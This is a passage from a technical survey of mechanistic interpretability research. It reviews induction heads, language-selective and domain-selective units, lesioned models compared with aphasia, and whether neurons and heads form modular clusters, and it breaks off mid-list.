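The best-studied specialized heads are induction heads. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the current token is "Mrs", an induction head attends to "Dalloway" and raises its probability. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) identifies these heads by giving the model 50 random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, it measures how much attention each head pays to the token that followed the current one the first time.

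Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries induction in several models. The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure how much each head's output varies across inputs. A head that always writes the same vector gets the minimum score of 1, and one whose output varies in many directions scores higher.
2. Keep the heads that attend to the token an induction head should attend to, usually at least 50 times as much as they would if they spread their attention evenly.
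3. Ablate these heads together and compare the damage with that from random heads in the same layers.

The method is named after its first step, which uses the spectrum (the singular values) of a matrix of the head's outputs. But in the models with around a billion parameters, this step mostly picked out general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so finding induction heads depended mainly on the second step.

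In OLMo 1B, which has 256 heads, ablating two heads reduced accuracy on repeated random patterns from 1.00 to 0.05 percent. In OLMoE, a related model that activates about a billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time, the full effect required ablating four heads. The function is spread more widely in Pythia 1B, where ablating three heads removed 94 percent of the accuracy, ablating six removed 99 percent, and reducing it to zero required ablating eleven.

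The starting accuracies were very low, between 1 and 5 percent. In OLMo 1B, correct answers fell from about 20 out of 2,000 to one. The random controls for Pythia 1B were also erratic. Ablating one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4 to 36 percent, and Xu could not find out why. Random sets in OLMo 1B had little effect, so the result for its two heads is more credible. But those two heads don't work alone. Induction heads rely on heads that attend to the previous token, and induction also disappeared when Xu ablated nine of these.

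Such heads can be in different layers in separately trained copies of the same model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting points, and each copy learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one copy, ablating four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 84 to 15 percent, while ablating four others in that layer had no effect. In the other five copies, the heads that stood out were in the last three of the eight layers.

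### Which abilities need induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier parts of the prompt to make better predictions. Ablating them in small models without MLP blocks removed almost all of this ability, but the evidence for models with MLP blocks was only suggestive. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova removed a few induction heads from larger models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to 32 percent, close to random guessing, and the models benefited much less from examples in the prompt.

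Yin and Steinhardt showed that much of the effect that removing induction heads has on learning from examples is due to a second type of head, the *function vector head*. Its output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this output to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. Few heads score in the top 2 percent on both measures, but heads that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some function vector heads.

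Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function vector heads by ablating each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads harmed learning from examples about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads still did serious harm. Induction heads mattered more for a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three more models.

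The separation is even clearer for copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token heads, which copy the next token, from word heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate words. Ablating the word heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at copying verbatim. This is a double dissociation like the one in the imaginary model X, although the results were less clear for Pythia 6.9B, one of the four models they tested.

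When 32 of its token heads were ablated, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence that it had been able to copy exactly. The model could still copy lists of ordinary English words when either the token heads or the heads that copy by meaning were ablated, because it can copy such lists either way.

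## Neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning

Arithmetic, rhyming and copying are narrow abilities. Brain scans suggest that separate networks of brain regions support much broader ones. One network responds to language, and another to demanding tasks such as arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. A third is active when people think about what others believe, and a fourth when they predict how objects will behave. Several research groups have looked for a similar division inside language models, some using methods adapted from brain research.

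### The localizer method

Neuroscientists find the language network with a *localizer*, an experiment that compares brain responses to two kinds of input. A person in a scanner reads ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences count as that person's language network. Regions that only process print respond about equally to both, so the comparison excludes them.

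AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran this experiment on ten models with up to 13 billion parameters:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and record every entry of the residual stream after every layer. In Llama 3 8B, this gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.
2. For each unit, calculate how reliably its activation is larger on sentences than on non-words.
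3. Set the top 1 percent of units, the "language units", to zero and test the model.
4. Repeat the test with the same number of random units.

The second step uses Welch's t, which divides the difference between the two means by its uncertainty:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here x̄₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on sentences, and x̄₂ and s₂ are those on non-words. A unit with a mean of 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, and a standard deviation of 0.4 on both, has a t of about 5.5.

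These units are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Each layer adds to the stream, so an entry's value largely carries over to the next layer, and the same entry can count as a language unit several times.

Ablating the language units made the models' output unintelligible. Without those units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool" over and over, but it finished the sentence correctly when random units were ablated instead. Ablating only 0.125 percent of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

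AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success finding specialized units for reasoning. They looked for units for demanding tasks by comparing hard arithmetic to easy arithmetic. They looked for units for social reasoning by comparing stories about people who hold false beliefs to stories about photographs or maps that no longer match the world. They found specialized units for demanding tasks in three of ten models and for social reasoning in four. They used only one benchmark for each ability, so the variation between models may partly come from the tests.

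Even for language, the result shows that the language units are necessary, but not that they serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand any question posed in words, so it fails at everything else too. People with damage confined to the language network, by contrast, can often still calculate and reason.

*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) suggests that the damage may have nothing to do with language. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing these outliers less precisely can ruin a model. The localizer would select an outlier that also happened to distinguish sentences from non-words, and zeroing a few of those might be enough to garble the output. It would not select a unit for its size alone,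 since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t unchanged. A random set of units would contain few outliers, so it is a weak control for this problem.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues tested six larger models with a narrower contrast. The models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The 46 tasks cover language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consists of *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, changing "86 + 15 =" to "86 + 16 =" changes the sum, and changing "Ali just won the competition" to "Ali just lost the competition" changes how Ali feels.

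The study scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching, so a neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change in the prompt and affects the answer. For each task, the study kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one list. This overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. In a model with 2 million neurons, each list has 2,000. Two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 of them. Two tasks in different domains would share about 120, which is a small part of each list but many more than the two or so that random lists would share.

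Overlap alone does not show that the neurons matter, so Han and colleagues used a form of resample ablation on one task's top neurons while the model did a different task. For example, when the model was answering a question about code, they replaced the activations of the neurons selected for addition with those neurons' activations on the other prompt in the code pair, which had the opposite answer. The table shows overlap in percent and accuracy in percentage points.

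| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within / across domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 / 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 / 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 / 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 / 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9 / 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

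The last row depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons because it has so many tasks. If the four domains counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant. Ablating neurons selected for other domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop from ablating neurons selected for other social tasks.

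In all six models, the average loss was much larger within domains (18.2 to 26.4 points) than across them (2.1 to 3.8), with no clear trend by model size. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 23.5 points within domains and 3.8 across them, and the 123-billion-parameter one lost 23.1 and 2.7.

### Could the prompts explain the domains?

Tasks in the same domain have similar wording. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings, so the neurons might be responding to the topic of the prompt. Han and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2 small, overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. When they left out the language tasks, the ratio for GPT-2 small fell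 to 1.6 and was only borderline significant.

The prompts alone therefore don't produce the four domains. But GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair, so it barely responded to the difference between them. A better model might respond to the meanings of the words without doing any physical or social reasoning.

A second control tests this possibility more directly. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically and scored how well the groups matched their four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Grouping by the meaning of the prompts scored 0.39 with SBERT, a model that represents whole sentences, and 0.36 with representations of single words. Grouping by Qwen2.5 32B's own input token embeddings scored 0.04.

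Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This extra overlap was significant in every comparison, but smallest when prompt similarity was measured with SBERT, the best of the measures of meaning. Word meaning could therefore explain part of the result, but not all of it.

The format of the questions is harder to rule out as an explanation. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a third case, and three social tasks use a similar one. This may partly explain why physical reasoning overlaps most with other domains. In formal reasoning, many answers are numbers, so neurons that favour number tokens could look like neurons for arithmetic. However, arithmetic problems spelled out in words shared neurons with problems written in digits.

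### What minimal pairs leave out

Comparing minimal pairs cancels out everything that the two prompts have in common. If a neuron has an activation of 7 on both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" because it responds to addition problems, the difference is zero and so is the neuron's score, however much the answer depends on it. The method would also miss a neuron that all 46 tasks need if its activation never differed between the prompts in a pair.

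The low overlap between domains therefore applies to neurons that help decide between two answers. The domains could still share a lot of other machinery. None of the controls can rule this out, because they all start from neurons selected with minimal pairs.

Han and colleagues also examined only MLP neurons, and only at the last token of the prompt. Models do much of the processing of a problem at earlier tokens, and attention heads carry the results to later ones. This analysis would therefore miss the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found, which both mathematics and programming depend on. The evidence shows some separation among MLP neurons late in the computation, but not whether the heads that supply their input are equally specialized.

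Two tasks in the same domain share only about a quarter of their top neurons, so a domain is not a fixed set of neurons that all its tasks use. The best evidence that the shared neurons matter is that ablating one task's neurons lowered performance on other tasks in the domain by an average of 25.9 points.

However, that figure depends on the replacement values. Giving a neuron its activation from the prompt with the opposite answer removes information and also pushes the model towards that answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 32B with mean and zero ablation. The table gives the loss in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

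| Domain | Opposite-answer values | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage is still greater within domains, which supports the claim that the neurons are domain-specific, but the evidence that they are necessary is much weaker. Merely setting their activations to zero or to their average leaves the model with most of its ability on related tasks, which suggests that other neurons can supply much of the same information.

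Specificity also declines as the lists get longer, because the most influential neurons are fairly specialized and the many weaker ones are much less so. With the top 5 percent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 percent, average overlap is 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them. Ablating these larger sets in Qwen2.5 32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them.

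### Circuits for grammar, facts and reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle reached a more sceptical conclusion about language after comparing whole circuits. They distinguish *formal* linguistic tasks, which require getting the form of language right, from *functional* ones, which use language to reason or recall facts. Their five formal tasks include matching verbs to subjects and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks include choosing between the names Mary and John, naming a country's capital, and tracking which object is in which box.

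The study covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, it used EAP-IG to find a circuit, the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance. If these models had a language network like the brain's, circuits for different formal tasks should overlap a lot with each other and little with circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap was only slightly higher between formal tasks (15 percent) than between formal and functional ones (11 percent).

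Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, and most of the edges common to all circuits connected two MLP blocks. This shared "backbone" spanned the model's full depth, so it was more than an early stage that prepares the input. Excluding the backbone from the comparison at least halved the size of the circuits, but the median overlap across all pairs of tasks fell only from 11 to 10 percent.

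Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, a measure they call *cross-task faithfulness*. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on the direction. Automatic grouping based on these scores put all the formal tasks together. Even so, the formal tasks' circuits are not interchangeable, since a typical circuit for one formal task recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

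The results of Hanna and colleagues and those of Han and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Han and colleagues found a lower overlap among language tasks, at 9.9 percent. The large difference is in the overlap between language and other domains, which was 1.0 percent for Han and colleagues' neurons and 11 percent for Hanna and colleagues' circuits. Hanna and colleagues had to include enough edges to perform the task, while Han and colleagues kept only the strongest neurons. With their longest lists of neurons, Han and colleagues found overlaps of 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them, close to the figures for whole circuits.

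The units of analysis also differ. A circuit made of components includes or excludes a whole MLP block, so it can't show which neurons inside the block matter. Han and colleagues found neurons for all four domains in the same middle and late layers, but the sets of neurons overlapped little. Two tasks can therefore use the same MLP blocks and still depend on different neurons.

Hanna and colleagues also tested what they call neurons and found low overlap between all tasks. But these units are entries in a component's output. Arora and colleagues found such entries much less suitable than MLP neurons for finding small circuits, so this test does not settle whether formal tasks share MLP neurons. Model size may also matter, because the largest model Hanna and colleagues studied has a third as many parameters as the smallest one Han and colleagues used.

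### Units for grammatical agreement

Language might be too broad a category to correspond to one set of units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the localizer method to 67 grammatical phenomena in English. For each phenomenon, they ran seven models (1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters) on 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They selected the 1 percent of entries in the residual stream that best distinguished the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

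Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the units were consistent by splitting the pairs for each phenomenon in half and running the localizer on each half. Between 63 and 95 percent of the units appeared both times, compared with 1 percent for random selection. When they paired grammatical sentences with each other and arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical, only 1.03 percent recurred. This weakens the objection about outliers, because units selected only for their unusual size or variability should have recurred there too.

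Ablating the units lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Google's Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. Ablation did not lower accuracy more for phenomena with more consistent units. A unit can thus respond reliably to a grammatical error without the model depending on it to judge the sentence.

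Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no general grammar units. No unit in any model was among the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena, and the most general unit was in the top 1 percent for 52. Many traditional categories of grammar also did not correspond to shared units. For example, pairs of phenomena involving quantifiers shared about 2 percent of their units on average, slightly less than they shared with phenomena from other categories.

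Agreement was the main exception. It includes matching a verb to its subject ("the keys are"), a determiner to its noun ("these dishes") and a pronoun such as "herself" to the person it refers to. Phenomena from different types of agreement shared 15 to 23 percent of their units with each other, but only 6 to 8 percent with phenomena that don't involve agreement. The overlap was higher within a single type, reaching 69 percent for determiners and nouns.

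Some of this sharing may reflect a general response to odd words. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs without breaking any grammatical rule, the units that responded had a 13 percent overlap with the agreement units, close to the 15 percent that pronoun agreement shared with other types of agreement.

The same approach can compare languages. In Gemma, units for agreement in Russian overlapped with those for English by an average of 10 percent, while those for Chinese overlapped with English by only 2 percent. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement, with a correlation of 0.46. Agreement in a multilingual model therefore seems to use units that are partly shared across languages.

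### Damaged models and aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage. People with *Broca's aphasia* speak haltingly and with poor grammar but often understand others fairly well, while people with *Wernicke's aphasia* speak fluently but make little sense. If damaging particular units in a language model produced the same two patterns, it would suggest that the model, like the brain, handles grammar and meaning with partly separate machinery.

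Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, found some support for this. They trained copies of two models, OLMo and OLMoE, on transcripts of patients with each type of aphasia and noted which units contributed most to the training. OLMo has ordinary MLP blocks, while OLMoE has 64 alternative "expert" blocks in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. Wang and colleagues then damaged up to 2 percent of the units in the original models and gave them a text version of a clinical aphasia test.

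Damaging the selected units lowered the scores more than damaging the same number of random units. In OLMo, the scores after "Broca" and "Wernicke" damage converged as more units were lost, but in OLMoE they remained further apart. The evidence for separate sets of units therefore comes mainly from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The scores measure how severe the impairment is, so a lower total does not show which kind of aphasia a model resembles. Wang and colleagues illustrate the kind of aphasia with a few sample answers, including one in which OLMoE with "Broca" damage replied only "Yes" when asked how it was.

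In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared the symptoms of damaged models with those of human aphasia and found little resemblance. They zeroed parts of the weight matrices in five models of about 1 billion parameters, one matrix and one layer at a time. Another language model checked the 112,426 outputs for up to 21 symptoms, along with 6,000 samples of speech from people with and without aphasia.

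The damaged models showed every symptom on the list, but in different proportions from the human samples. Difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2 percent of the human samples and 0.3 percent of the models' outputs. Repetition loops appeared in 10.9 percent of the human samples and 43.4 percent of the models' outputs. In a smaller set that clinicians labelled, 50 of the 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model samples did.

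Roll and colleagues found that damage to MLP blocks led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention disproportionately affected fluency and the sounds of words, as inferred from spelling. But the difference was small, and the effects also depended on the layer. Errors of grammar and meaning came mostly from damage to the earlier layers, and damage to the last 30 percent of layers had almost no effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so these results may not apply to larger models.

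Wang and colleagues looked for units linked to each type of aphasia, while Roll and colleagues damaged the models systematically without selecting units for any type. Roll and colleagues agree that researchers can find lesions that resemble one type of human aphasia more than another if they look for them, but object to treating a partial resemblance as evidence that models and brains are organized the same way.

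*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more thorough search for such lesions. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize types of aphasia and to distinguish all of them from "model scrambles", such as loops and stray brackets. They then ablated attention heads in combination until the classifier rated a model's retelling of *Cinderella*, or its instructions for making a sandwich, as probably matching the target type. They then restored every head whose ablation was not needed for this result.

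The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, text and target. Methods that selected units by comparing a model's text or internal responses with patients' transcripts succeeded in only 2 to 10. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 percent of the damaged models' answers, so the search's success was not simply due to the classifier's mistakes. But because the search stops only when the output sounds like Broca's aphasia, it shows that damaging some combination of heads can produce that style, not that the intact model uses those heads for grammar. The heads found for different types of aphasia also overlapped heavily, whereas a double dissociation between grammar and meaning would require largely separate heads.

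## Whether neurons and heads fall into clusters

Researchers studying arithmetic, copying or grammar usually choose a function first and then look for the units that perform it. They can also group a network's units first, without choosing a task, and then examine what each group does. If functions are localized, the units that serve one function should be more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the network. *Clusterability* is how well a network's units divide into groups with this pattern of connections.

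Neurons and heads can be clustered by structural links, which come from the weights, or by functional links, which come from the model's activity. Two units have a structural link if the output of one feeds strongly into the other, and a functional link if both tend to affect the answer on the same inputs. The two methods may produce different clusters, so evidence for one kind of cluster is not automatically evidence for the other.

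### Two scores for a division into groups

Suppose six units, A to F, are joined by seven links, each with a weight of 1. A, B and C are all linked to each other, as are D, E and F, and the seventh link joins C to D. The natural division is between C and D.

*Normalized cut*, or n-cut, adds up the share of each group's link weight that leads out of the group:

n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

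Here cut(X) is the total weight of the links from group X to other groups, and vol(X) is the sum of each unit's total link weight over the units in X, so a link inside the group counts twice. Groups ABC and DEF each have a vol of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and a cut of 1, so n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Dividing by the number of groups gives roughly the share of link weight that crosses a boundary, here 0.14. The unnatural division into ABD and CEF cuts five links and has an n-cut of 10/7, or 1.43.

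*Newman modularity*, or Q, is higher for better divisions. It compares the weight inside the groups with the weight that chance would put there:

Q = (1/2T) × Σ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2T)

The sum runs over all pairs of units i and j in the same group. T is the total weight of all links, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, and kᵢ is the total weight of i's links. The term kᵢkⱼ/2T is the weight to expect between i and j if someone rewired the graph at random but left each unit's total unchanged. Collecting the terms by group gives

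Q = Σ [inside(X)/T − (vol(X)/2T)²]

where inside(X) is the weight of the links within X. ABC and DEF each contain three of the seven links and half of the link ends, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36. For ABD and CEF it is 2 × (1/7 − 1/4) = −0.21.

### Why a score needs a null model

A ring of 100 units, each linked only to its two neighbours, has no natural groups, because every unit is in the same position. Yet cutting the ring into ten arcs of ten units gives a Q of 0.80, more than twice the score of the two triangles. Each arc contains 9 of the 100 links and a tenth of the link ends, so Q is 10 × (0.09 − 0.1²).

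Q already subtracts what random wiring would give, but only for a division chosen in advance. A clustering algorithm searches for a division with a high score, and it will find one even in a random graph. The score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores the same algorithm finds on a *null model*, a set of otherwise similar graphs that lack the structure in question.

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan, Hod and colleagues used shuffled weights as the null model. They trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, set 90 percent of the weights to zero, and divided the neurons into four groups with a low n-cut. They shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times, repeating the clustering each time. Shuffling keeps the layers and the weights' values but changes which neurons each weight connects.

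An untrained network would have been a poor substitute for the shuffled networks as a baseline. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels. The networks learned nothing, but removing most of their weights still lowered n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09, where a lower score means stronger clustering. Shuffled versions scored 2.08, so the drop came from having fewer weights, not from how they were arranged.

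The table shows the results for ten networks per row. *Dropout* means switching off random neurons during training.

| Images | Dropout | Networks more clusterable than all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut, trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | No | 7 | 2.00 / 2.04 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Yes | 10 | 1.84 / 2.04 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | No | 10 | 1.88 / 1.99 |
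| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Yes | 10 | 1.73 / 2.01 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | No | 1 | 2.06 / 2.00 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | Yes | 9 | 1.84 / 2.00 |

Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than any of their shuffled versions. Even where the difference was reliable, it was small. An n-cut of 2.00 with four groups means that about half of the link weight connects different groups, compared with 51 percent in the shuffled networks. Filan and colleagues called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

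*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to larger image classifiers. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. A medium-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 usually was not, unless training included both dropout and the removal of weights.

They also tested whether clusters appear when a task has separable parts. Some networks saw two different digits side by side and had to add them, so processing each half separately would help. Others saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. The adding networks were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but their n-cut was no lower than that of the naming networks.

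However, weights can cluster even when a task has no obvious subtasks. In the 2020 study, ten networks memorized random labels for 3,000 random images. Each network was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions, and the average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on the clothing images without dropout. Clusters in the weights therefore need not correspond to different functions.

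### The head graph of GPT-2

In those image networks, a single weight connects one neuron to another in the next layer. Two attention heads in a transformer have no such weight between them, because each writes to the residual stream and reads from it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead calculates how far the directions one component writes to overlap with the directions another reads from:

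C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix the first component writes with, R is the matrix the second reads with, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C ranges from 0 to 1. For two MLP neurons, it measures how closely one neuron's output vector lines up with the other's input vector. With random orientations, C² averages 1 divided by the width of the residual stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small, so a typical C would be about 0.04.

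A head can use an earlier head's output in three ways, two of which affect where it attends and one what it copies. Counting each way separately, GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between heads. Nearly half are clearly stronger than chance, so Wang kept only the 1,051 that were unusually strong compared with links of the same kind between layers the same distance apart. Combining the three kinds gives 717 linked pairs among 133 of the 144 heads. The Louvain clustering algorithm divided these heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a modularity (Q) of 0.283. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

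Wang does not report Q for shuffled versions of this graph. A standard approximation for the Q of the best division of a random graph is 0.97 × √((1 − p)/(pn)), where n is the number of units and p is the share of pairs with a link. For 133 heads and 717 links, it gives 0.28. The approximation ignores differences in link weight and in how many links each head has, so it can't replace shuffling the graph. Still, it suggests that a Q of 0.283 is not by itself evidence that the heads form clusters.

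The stability of the division is better evidence. Wang ran Louvain ten times with different random seeds, and Q stayed between 0.264 and 0.285. The other nine divisions matched the first with an average score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random graphs tend to have many different divisions with nearly equal Q, so this much agreement suggests some real structure.

Ablation provides the strongest evidence. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads in every run, although Wang had built the graph from the weights alone. Wang measured copying by giving the model a block of 128 random tokens twice in a row and recording how much better it predicted the second block. Mean ablation of the community removed 94.7 percent of this improvement, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

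The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8 percent, as expected, since Wang had identified them by their copying behaviour. Ablating only the other 25 heads destroyed 72.9 percent, so the grouping by weights had put the induction heads together with others that are also needed for copying.

The community does more than copy, though. Ablating it raised the model's average loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which amounts to giving the correct next token about 40 percent less probability. Wang ablated only this community, because its function was known in advance, so the experiment did not test whether the other four have functions of their own.

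Wang repeated the procedure on five more models. The table shows the percentage of the copying improvement that each ablation destroyed.

| Model | Heads in the community | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
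| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Figures above 100 mean that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one. The result is clear for the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-Neo, damaging random heads does almost as much harm as damaging the community, and Wang does not count that result as evidence. In Pythia 2.8B, the community holds 43 percent of all heads, so half of the "random" heads from the same layers had to come from the community. Damaging random heads outside it did little harm, but a group this large hardly counts as a localized function.

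### Whether weight clusters match functions

Wang's result concerns heads and one ability. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, tested the match for MLP neurons and many kinds of text. In each layer of Mistral 7B, they sorted the neurons into 128 equal groups by the similarity of their input weights. Separately, they compared each neuron's average activity on one kind of text, such as physics or computer code, with its activity on general text. For each kind, they used this comparison to select enough neurons that ablating them lowered the model's accuracy on that text by about 20 percent.

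These neurons were often fairly specific, with some odd exceptions. Ablating the physics neurons reduced accuracy on physics text to 79 percent of its original level, but left chemistry at 96 percent and code at 99 percent. However, ablating the neurons selected for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 percent, a much larger drop than ablating the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves caused.

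Pochinkov and colleagues then counted how many of the selected neurons fell into each weight-based group. If the groups were unrelated to the kind of text, the neurons would be spread about evenly among them. The neurons were more concentrated in particular groups in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, so the weight clusters partly predict function. The match was closer in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. A vision transformer gave a similar result, with the closest match in the early layers.

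The random copy also revealed a problem with measuring function by activity. Kinds of text whose neurons overlapped in the trained model often overlapped in the untrained one too, because similar texts contain similar words, which activate similar neurons in any network. Training reduced the overlaps in Mistral overall, although closely related kinds of text, such as the two collections of medical papers, kept theirs or gained more. Even so, an overlap in a trained model is not enough to show that training created a shared mechanism. Han and colleagues had similar difficulty separating their domain-selective neurons from the effects of shared wording.

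Links between individual neurons also give some information about their function. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 2,066 pairs in which one neuron's output vector closely matches a later neuron's input vector (C of at least 0.5). On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The 1,000 neurons with the strongest links into the five induction heads accounted for 19.5 percent of the copying improvement, compared with 0.1 percent for matched random neurons. The top 100 accounted for less than 1 percent, so this contribution is spread over many neurons.

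Clusters in the weights can therefore point to units that share a function, but the match is partial. Neither study settles how clusterable large language models are in the sense that Filan and colleagues defined. Filan and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left other kinds of network as an open question. Wang reports Q for one small language model but does not compare it with shuffled graphs, while Pochinkov and colleagues measured how well their groups matched function, not how well the groups separate. The missing experiment is to score the weight graph of a large model, shuffle the weights within each layer, and score it again.

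### Groups based on skills and activity

Other studies build groups from what a model does. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, worked with three models from the Llama family. Their units are whole weight matrices, such as the one that computes a layer's attention queries. They built the graph in three steps:

1. ChatGPT 3.5 listed the cognitive skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice tests.
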